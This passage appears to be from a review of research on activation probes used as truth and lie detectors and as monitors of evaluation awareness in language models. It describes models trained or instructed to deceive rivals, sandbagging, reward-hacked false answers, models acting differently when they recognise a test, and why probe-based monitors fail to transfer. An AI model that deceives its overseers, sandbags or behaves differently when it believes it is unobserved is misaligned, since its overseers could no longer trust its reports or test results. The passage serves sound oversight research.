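| Riga is in Estonia | 0 | 1 | false | false |
| Staakess is in Marbate | 0 | 0 | false | true |

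Both probes classify every ordinary statement correctly, so testing them on ordinary statements can't distinguish them. They give opposite answers for the sentence about the invented city, and each assigns its answer as high a probability as it does for statements about Riga. A probe that used both numbers might give the sentence a probability of 0.5, but that value could also mean that the probe doesn't work on this kind of sentence.

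Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They let three binary probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which turns each score into a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. They counted a set with both labels or none as "neither". The binary probes still classified many of the invented statements as clearly true or clearly false.

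The researchers then fitted separate linear probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined them. The combined probe also learned which tokens carry the signal, since "The city of Riga is in" can't be true or false before the next word. It did better than the binary probes, both on the subject it was trained on and on new ones. The weights for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of one line. The opposition was weakest for the probe that transferred best.

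They also pushed the activations along each probe's "true" direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct word than that of a random word. In units of the remaining variation, the effect was 0.44 for the new probe, 0.41 for one based on Bürger and colleagues' two directions and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's. The probe based on Bürger and colleagues' directions had transferred poorly, so a direction can influence a model's answers and still be a bad basis for reading its beliefs on new subjects.

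The "neither" signal could be a reaction to strange names like "Staakess", since models have internal features for unfamiliar entities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that they need more natural examples. Using well-known names in open questions, such as who will win the next Olympic marathon, would test whether the signal still appears when a model recognizes the name but doesn't know the answer.

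### How general and specific directions can coexist

After these results it is tempting to conclude that models have no general representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this doesn't follow. They fitted linear probes to Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
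- logical, about what follows from what
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, about behaviour most people accept

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was flattery, where the model changed its answer to a science question after a user claiming to be an expert preferred another answer. The other was what the researchers call expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers counted true statements as lies here because the user had asked for false ones.

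In the opposite direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. The training labels may help explain this. False statements were the honest ones in those examples, so if the model still represented plain truth under that prompt, the probe would have learned to treat truth as evidence that a statement was dishonest.

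A single probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on every one. This can happen even though most of the separate probes fail on flattery. Suppose, for example, that an activation contains three numbers. The first tracks truth on every subject, with a strength of 1. The second tracks truth about cities with a strength of 3 and is noise on other subjects, and the third does the same for flattery. All three have noise with a standard deviation of 2. A probe fitted on cities then has weights (1, 3, 0), and one fitted on flattery has weights (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is only 0.1, although both use the first number.

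| Probe | AUROC on cities | AUROC on flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on cities | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| General number alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fitted on both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fitted on both, with the general number deleted | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The city probe fails on flattery because noise from the city number drowns out the weak general signal. A direction that works everywhere can therefore still exist when transfer is poor and cosine similarity is low, as Ying and colleagues say.

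In the last row, joint training succeeds almost as well even though the model has no general number, because the probe can add up one specific signal for each subject. Successful joint training therefore doesn't show that a model has a general number. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that a probe fitted on all their tasks did about as well as the plain sum of the separate probes. A better test is to try the probe on a subject it wasn't fitted on. In the toy model, a probe fitted on two subjects has an AUROC of 0.62 on a third, and one fitted on 40 subjects has 0.74, close to the limit of 0.76. Without the general number, both would do no better than chance. Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that transfer improved after training on more than 40 datasets. Together with the transfer among five kinds of truth, this is reasonable evidence for some shared signal.

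Ying and colleagues looked for both general and domain-specific directions. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to get several general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. After they removed the general directions and others that several domains shared, new probes still worked well on their own domain but barely better than chance on the rest.

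They also replaced the ordinary cosine with one that takes account of how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations on the test data. This measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores agree with a good probe's will also do well. But the result does show that ordinary cosines can make probes look more different than they are.

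Finally, Ying and colleagues added these directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects change the odds by only 5 to 7%, and they don't show whether the model uses the general direction at all. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be just a sum of specific ones, which would make it useful for monitoring but not for steering.

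### Model families and sizes

Probes fail to transfer in every model family tested, but the size of the failure varies a lot. Haller and colleagues' non-linear probe declined most steeply on the 70-billion-parameter Llama (slope −1.53) and almost not at all on Gemma 3 4B (−0.07). In the Llama models, P(True) became slightly more robust with size, so a larger model's answers can be more robust even when the probe does worse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar that, under standard training, a change of style alone reduced probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance accuracy.

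Training a model for chat can also make probes less accurate. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on four of their kinds of truth and tested them on flattery. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59, and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Training a model to be a pleasant assistant seems to move its representation of flattery away from its representation of other falsehoods, so a probe that works on a base model may not work on the chatbot.

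Lie detectors tend to catch instructed lies better in more capable models, but greater capability doesn't solve the problem of transfer to a new kind of lie. In Cooney's study, which covered the widest range of models, the rank correlation between a model's capability and how well detectors caught instructed lies was 0.41 to 0.71. On models trained to hide a belief, the median accuracy of detectors based on activations or output probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

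Better labels help probes generalize a little. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes pick up features, such as the length of an answer, that happen to correlate with correctness in one dataset. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to classify whether that word was right. Every answer appears with both words, so its length or style can't predict the label. They trained non-linear probes with this method and with the usual one on TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to two other sets of questions.

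| Model | HaluEval, balanced labels | HaluEval, usual labels | PopQA, balanced labels | PopQA, usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The probe trained on balanced labels did better in five of six cases. The two probes also used different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models have a transferable signal of correctness, but all three datasets contain short factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues had already found transfer among questions of that kind.

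They also conclude that one straight direction misses part of the signal, since linear probes usually did worse. The experiment's design may explain this result, because the right label depends on whether the added word matches the answer's correctness. "True" after a correct answer and "False" after a wrong one both count as agreement. If an activation merely stores the answer's correctness and the added word as two separate numbers, a non-linear probe can compute the label from them, but a linear probe can't.

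### What a failed transfer can mean

A probe may fail on new material for at least three reasons. The model may not have the belief, the model may encode the belief differently in that material, or the probe may have learned the wording of its training examples. Fitting a second probe on the new material helps to distinguish between these explanations.

| New material | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
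|---|---|---|---|
| Negated facts | 37–41% accuracy | No loss of AUROC | The probe learned a feature of affirmative sentences |
| Counting among five cities | AUROC 0.57 | AUROC 0.82 | The model encodes the result differently |
| Three-step sums, with a question in front | Not decisive | AUROC 0.59 | The model may not have worked out the answer |

The first row combines two studies of different models, so it is only suggestive. In the last row, a small model has to check statements like "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" in a single pass, without writing out any steps, and it may well have no belief about whether they are true. Confirming this would require asking the model too, which Poulis and colleagues didn't do. If it answered correctly, the information would have to be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

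A probe that succeeds after refitting may have learned the wording of the new examples, so it needs to be compared with a text-only classifier like Garg's.

Refitting a probe requires labels, but auditors most want probes for questions that have no labels, such as whether a model believes its operator is lying to it. For these questions, the auditor can only use the frozen probe. Its successes on other subjects are some evidence that it will work, and that evidence is stronger when those subjects differ more from one another. If the probe classifies a statement as false, the auditor can't tell which of the three explanations applies, or whether the model disbelieves the statement.

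## When a probe for truth measures the expected answer instead

A truth probe can also rank false answers above true ones. Researchers have reported AUROCs well below 0.5 for truth and honesty probes, in some cases after the model was trained further. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu shows that the labels used to fit the probe can produce this result while the truth remains easy to read. An AUROC below 0.5 is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth or has stopped representing it.

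### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and gives a rival the opposite value. It replies with one letter, using a code in the user's message, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The game picks a new code for every trial, so a probe can't find the answer just by predicting the next letter. These two trials differ in a single word:

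| Label | User is an ally | User is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |
| Expected letter | K | L |

If nobody has caught a model lying, researchers have only honest examples from it, so it is natural to fit a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On every ally trial, the true bit equals the expected answer, so the probe could be detecting either, and testing it on held-out ally trials can't show which. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing.

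It has an exact consequence. Fitting one probe for the true bit and another for the expected answer gives the same weights, because the activations and labels are the same. Each rival trial therefore gets a single score $s$, whichever name the probe has. If $t$ is the true bit, the expected answer on a rival trial is $1 - t$. Ignoring ties,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_{t=1} > s_{t=0}), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s_{t=0} > s_{t=1}) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

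For example, take two rival trials with a true bit of 1 and scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 and scores of 0.5 and 0.9. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the expected answer. The two AUROCs add up to 1 whatever the model does. A probe that found no trace of the true bit would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so an AUROC near 0 means the activations must still carry some information about it.

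### Ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes

Fitting the probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true bit, fixes this because the true bit and the expected answer then differ in half of the examples. Jayabahu compared the two kinds of probe on models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false ones to rivals, and on models that were only instructed in the system prompt to deceive rivals. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials. Both probes use the same final-layer activations.

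| Model | How it learned the game | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rewards, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
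| Mistral 7B | rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models never learned to deceive. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so the answer was false about half the time. For these models, the probes fitted on ally cases did not reverse.

A toy model can reproduce this pattern. Suppose an activation has two components, the true bit and twice the answer the language model is about to give, where the bit and the answer are each 1 or −1. On ally trials the bit and the answer are always equal, so a probe that takes the difference between the average activations for the two values of the bit has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its score is then proportional to the true bit plus four times the answer.

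| Trials | Score if the bit is 1 | Score if the bit is 0 | AUROC for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, true answer | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Rival, opposite answer | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Rival, always answers 0 | −3 | −5 | 1 |

In mixed data, the model's answer agrees with the bit half the time, so the probe gives the answer no weight. The same algebra applies to probes that reverse on negated sentences.

The toy model also fits the results at different layers. Ally-fitted probes read the true bit well in earlier layers, where the model has presumably not yet determined its answer, and their predictions reversed only in later layers. In one of the trained Gemma models, the AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42.

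An instructed Mistral model is another exception that fits the same explanation. It lied to every rival, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. The model answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time, so its answers often differed from the true bit in the fitting data. The exceptions suggest that a probe reverses because of the answer the model is about to give, not the one it ought to give, but Jayabahu reports no direct test of this.

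At first, reward training seemed to cause the reversal. In a simpler version of the game without letter codes, the ally-fitted probe scored 0 on a trained Llama model and at least 0.985 on an instructed one. But the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both the trained and the instructed model always told allies the truth and lied to rivals. The probe scored 0 on all sixteen models, so the reversal doesn't show that training has taught a model to conceal something.

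### What the mixed-fitted probe recovers

The bit is written in the system prompt, which Jayabahu identifies as the most important limitation. A probe that reads the bit at the end of the prompt may have found a retained copy of the text rather than a belief.

In another version of the game, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. On an instructed Gemma model, the mixed-fitted probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence that the probe read something the model had worked out. However, this model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave correct answers to only 73.3% of allies, and three attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred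 bit failed.

The mixed-fitted probe also had about 700 training examples, while the ally-fitted probe had about 350, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More ally trials wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity, though, because every ally trial has it. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which an auditor may not have.

An AUROC of 1.000 also doesn't show that the model uses the bit. On the instructed Gemma model, Jayabahu pushed layer 32 activations along each probe's direction in rival trials where the bit was 1. Over the range of pushes, the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers from 16% to 93%, while the mixed-fitted direction, which read out the truth better, moved it only from 37% to 52%. Even the larger effect doesn't show that the direction represents truth, because the truthful answer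 was 1 in all these trials and the push may simply favour answering 1.

### Refitting the probe for every prompt

Refitting a probe is misleading if the new examples have the same ambiguity as the old ones. Jayabahu gave a Llama 3.1 8B model 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one wording and applied it to the other 14 without refitting it, and also fitted a new probe on ally trials under each of those 14.

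On rival trials, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Taken alone, the refitted probes' low scores look as if some prompts reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

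Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in the probes' scores. Under two of the wordings it lied to 80.3% and 80.5% of rivals, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Ally trials don't determine how much weight the probe gives to the truth and how much to the answer, so a small change in the activations may be enough to make a new fit track one instead of the other.

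A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. This probe's accuracy on ally trials fell to 79% under some wordings. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the game with a stated bit to inferred bits, its AUROC on one model fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. An auditor who compares prompts should therefore report results from both frozen and refitted probes. A large gap between them is a reason to distrust any explanation of how the prompts affected the model.

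### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

The same confusion affects probes that other researchers built for practical use. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested nine earlier probes for truth, lying or deception on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the model had to do a sum and put the result in square brackets. They compared a right answer in the wrong brackets, such as "(13)" for 7 + 6, with a wrong answer in the right brackets, such as "[11]". Eight of the nine probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but ranked lies above truths in two other tests.

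These probes apparently detect whether the model has followed its instructions, which usually coincides with telling the truth. This may also be why Ying and colleagues' probe, fitted on expectation-inverted lying, ranked ordinary truths backwards.

Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a new probe on simple facts and on questions for which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the brackets test, which is unsurprising because they had designed the data to separate truth from the expected answer. Stronger evidence comes from prompts that gave the model a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The new probe separated true from false answers following the same persona prompt with an average AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe.

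The score of Cooney's lie detector fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the researchers stopped pairing true answers with a neutral prompt and false ones with a persona. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, it scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones but only 0.171 on the persona answers. So there must be other confusions that nobody has identified yet.

### Scores that fall after further training

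Jayabahu discusses two reports of honesty probes scoring below chance. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, although the training never optimised against the probes. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261. These probes were trained on data from outside the coding domain, and probes trained on data from within it still worked.

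The second figure, 0.374, involves no further training of the model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on true statements that followed a prompt to be either honest or deceptive, then tested them on Gemma 2 9B's answers about facts it knew, under pressure to lie. The probe scored 0.374 when fitted with the usual pair of prompts and 0.697 when fitted with a pair about lying under pressure. The model and the test answers were the same, so the difference came from how the probe was fitted. The researchers chose the better pair after seeing the results, which makes 0.697 somewhat optimistic, but the choice of prompts also explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes.

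*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after training on logic puzzles about whether a goal can be derived from given facts and rules. The training rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. In ten runs, the model ended up giving this answer to at least 80% of the puzzles where it was false.

A linear probe fitted before the training still separated derivable from underivable goals in all ten models, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores for underivable goals had risen, so at its original cutoff the probe classified 55 to 98% of them as derivable, matching the models' false answers. This fits the toy model's prediction that when a model gives one answer regardless of the truth, the scores shift towards that answer but keep their order. An auditor who saw only the probe's yes-or-no classifications might have reported that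 the model had come to believe its false answers.

A probe's cutoff can also fail after an ordinary update to the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the frozen probe's false-alarm rate moved away from its target, even though refitting typically changed the probe's AUROC by no more than 0.01.

Training can also shift the representation itself, so that a probe fitted beforehand reads along the wrong direction. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes for properties such as harmful requests and private information on two models. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% of the original probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, compared with at most 3.3% after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually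 still there, but in a different direction. Truth probes may hold up better. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), truth probes fitted on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B worked almost as well on its post-trained versions as probes fitted on those versions.

Refitting a probe doesn't always recover all of the lost accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed an OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on code, using a probe that read which task the prompt had assigned to a name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitted probes reached 0.792, so about half of the drop remained. The model may have lost some of the information, or it may hold it in a form that a linear probe reads less well. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

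The average of 0.376 has several possible explanations. The training may have moved the representation of honesty, the coding tasks may differ in some other way from the data used to fit the probes, or the probes may have measured something aliased with honesty. Jayabahu did not reproduce that study and doesn't claim that aliasing explains it. The explanation with the least support is that the models stopped representing the truth, because that would pull the scores towards 0.5 rather than below it, and would be hard to reconcile with the probes that still worked.

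### An audit of the date

Suppose an auditor wants to find out what year a chatbot believes it is. The auditor writes 1,000 test conversations set in years from 2020 to 2032. Each has a system prompt that states the correct date and contains other clues to the date, such as a receipt or a news report. The auditor fits a probe for the year on 800 of the conversations, and it correctly predicts the year for all of the other 200.

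An operator's faulty clock might put the year 2031 in the system prompt of a conversation whose receipts are all from 2025. If the activation holds the prompt's year and the clues' year as two separate numbers, any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the original data equally well, because the two years match there.

| Weight on the prompt's year | Weight on the clues' year | Held-out R² | Reading after the fault |
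|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2031 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2028 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2025 |

If the two numbers are equally strong, ridge regression divides the weight between them and gives a reading close to 2028, a year that doesn't appear in the conversation. The auditor can prevent this by adding conversations in which the prompt and the clues disagree.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a flaw in some tests of whether a model knows an answer. These tests combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cutoff. The model gets the easy ones right and the later ones wrong, so a probe for correct answers may detect only whether a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to add obscure questions about events before the cutoff, which the model also gets wrong.

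A probe for the user's location also needs test cases where the user is not in the city listed in their profile. Otherwise, it may only detect the profile city. One such case is a user registered in Oslo who asks for a pharmacy near a hotel in Lima.

Even with mixed data, the auditor has to choose a label for the faulty conversation. The label "2025" produces a probe for the date in the clues, and "2031" produces one for the date in the prompt. Both probes may work perfectly. The auditor can't label the conversation with the year the chatbot assumes, because that is what the auditor is trying to find out. To learn that year, the auditor still needs to give the chatbot tasks that depend on the date, such as working out somebody's age.

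## Whether a model takes itself to be under test

A model can also be right or wrong about whether its conversation is a test or real use. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. Clues can include exam-style questions, contrived stories or a lack of news from after the training cutoff. Auditors care about this ability because developers decide whether to release a model partly on how it behaves in tests, and those results are a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Such a model might refuse to help a criminal in a test but agree in real use. It might also deliberately fail an exam on dangerous biology, which researchers call sandbagging.

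Asking a model afterwards doesn't settle what it assumed earlier, because the question raises the idea of a test. A model's unprompted remarks aren't a reliable guide either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

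Some evidence suggests that this awareness affects behaviour. In the system card (a published safety report) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes subtracting a direction for "testing" from the model's activations while another model played the user in simulated conversations. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Other directions related to testing had much smaller effects, and the rate of blackmail in a separate test stayed near zero. The increase may not mean that the model behaves worse in real use. Anthropic suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by thinking about tests, in which case it would also think about tests in real use.

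### A probe for test-like prompts

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B. Their most useful probe came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They averaged the activations at the answer "yes" and at the answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activation with this direction and averaged the results.

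They chose the layer and the cutoff using prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some typical of tests and some of real use. On these prompts the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for a count of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. The 0.816 is slightly inflated because they picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts.

They then applied the probe, with its cutoff unchanged, to prompts from other sources. The test prompts came from benchmarks of school mathematics, graduate science and other hard questions. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Alpaca, a set of short instructions. Of the six probes they compared, this one transferred best, even though its training data contained neither exam questions nor ordinary user requests.

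Finally, they ran the probe on four existing tests of deception:

| Test | Example of the situation | Prompts classified as test-like |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | A medical AI earns a reward if the patient picks the worse treatment | 37% |
| Roleplaying | A student has to explain late homework to a teacher | 81% |
| Sandbagging | A model has to hide what it knows about a dangerous subject | 94% |
| Insider Trading | An automated trader reports to its boss after an illegal trade | 100% |

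Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such tests may already look artificial to models. But their only control was Alpaca, whose instructions are much shorter and simpler. Genuine emails from a trading firm might also get test-like scores, and the 100% figure is hard to interpret without comparing the tests to emails like these.

### A belief or a style

The probe's mistakes suggest that it responds to style. Prompts that it classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified users' maths questions that resembled a benchmark. The probe could still be detecting a belief, because a model could infer from the same features that it is in a test. To tell whether the probe detects style or belief, researchers need tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like tests.

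Devbunova (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026) created such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting users' requests as exam questions. She trained one probe only on ordinary exam questions and ordinary requests, as is usual in this research, and another on all four kinds of prompt in the table. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
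|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe responds to the exam format. Devbunova matched the lengths of the exam questions and requests, and found that rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the exam format, had almost no effect on the probe's output.

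Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying context. But the probe may only have learned to recognise the four sources, since its held-out prompts came from the same four. An opening line of dialogue contains little that would reveal a test, so the perfect score in the second row seems more likely to reflect the benchmark's style.

The 94.5% is ambiguous too. If a user's request arrives as a multiple-choice question with four options, a model might reasonably take it for a test, and an accurate probe of that belief would then output "test". Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, which the model can't see. Nguyen and colleagues' probe wasn't trained on this contrast, but they didn't try it on reformatted requests.

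This ambiguity may not matter much to someone who designs tests. In a workshop abstract, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues treat the probe as a measure of how authentic a prompt looks. If a prompt scores as test-like, the designer has a reason to make it more realistic, whatever the model believes.

Experiments that push activations along such directions have had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence saying the model was in deployment recovered 83%. But Llama had been instructed to give wrong answers, so it could do so without using a belief about tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found negligible effects from steering at a single layer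 in three models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering made models mention tests more often, though a direction that merely promotes words about testing could have the same effect.

### A model with a built-in answer

To score a probe for this belief, researchers need to know whether the model took each prompt to be a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to signal its judgement. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested, and trained Qwen on these documents. Other researchers use the same method to plant false facts in models.

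At first Qwen reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and should print §. The researchers had another model edit this reasoning out, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions. The resulting model rarely mentions tests in its reasoning but still prints § in its answers. The researchers call it a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed to study a disease.

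The model printed § on 99.7% of questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and on 14.8% of WildChat conversations when a system prompt identified it as one of the fictional models. Adding a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation brought the rate below 1% on every benchmark tested, so the symbol doesn't depend on question format alone.

The § is still an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen had mentioned a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not where Qwen had been suspicious of the user's intentions (−0.09). In one set of tool-use tasks, it appeared only 6.3% of the time even when the model was told in the system prompt that it was under evaluation. A missing § therefore doesn't always mean that the model thinks the conversation is real.

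The researchers compared ten linear probes, all fitted on the original Qwen so that they couldn't learn what § means. Four were directions obtained by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about deployment, including two from earlier work by Hua and colleagues and one from Anthropic. The other six were trained on Qwen's written reasoning, which a judge model had labelled for signs of evaluation awareness. The researchers used the probes to predict whether § would appear, applying them at 11 positions in the text, always before the symbol.

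The best token position for the probe was just before the model started to reason. In a navigation task, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that the choice of token affected probe accuracy more than the choice of layer.

Donnelly and colleagues tested two other readouts. The Jacobian lens is the word-based readout that Sutradhar and Roger had applied to false facts. The activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into it. The table gives AUROCs at the best position.

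| Benchmark | Best probe | A direction from Hua and colleagues | Best Jacobian lens readout | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The probe's median score is 0.661, with two good scores above it and two close to guessing below. The good score on BBH means little because BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The researchers also used these same scores to pick the best of ten probes and 11 positions, so 0.661 is probably a little high.

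The four contrastive directions had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all of them scored below 0.5 on WildChat. Yet pushing activations along the direction in the table raised the rate of § on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing the other way on WildChat lowered the rate from 14.8% to 0.9%. This direction therefore influences the answer without predicting it, whereas the probe for calendar dates read a variable well along directions the model didn't need. The direction possibly fails to predict the answer because it came from prompts that state whether the conversation is a test, while in these benchmarks the model has to work that out from the questions.

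The information may still be there despite the low scores, because the extra training may have moved it to directions that probes fitted on the original Qwen can't read. Refitting the probes on the trained model could test this, but a refitted probe might only detect that the model is about to print §.

### Descriptions instead of scores

To use a probe for evaluation awareness, an auditor must already suspect that tests matter. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no such question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from copies of the model under study:

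1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers save an activation $h$ from one token.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a new list of numbers, $R(z)$.
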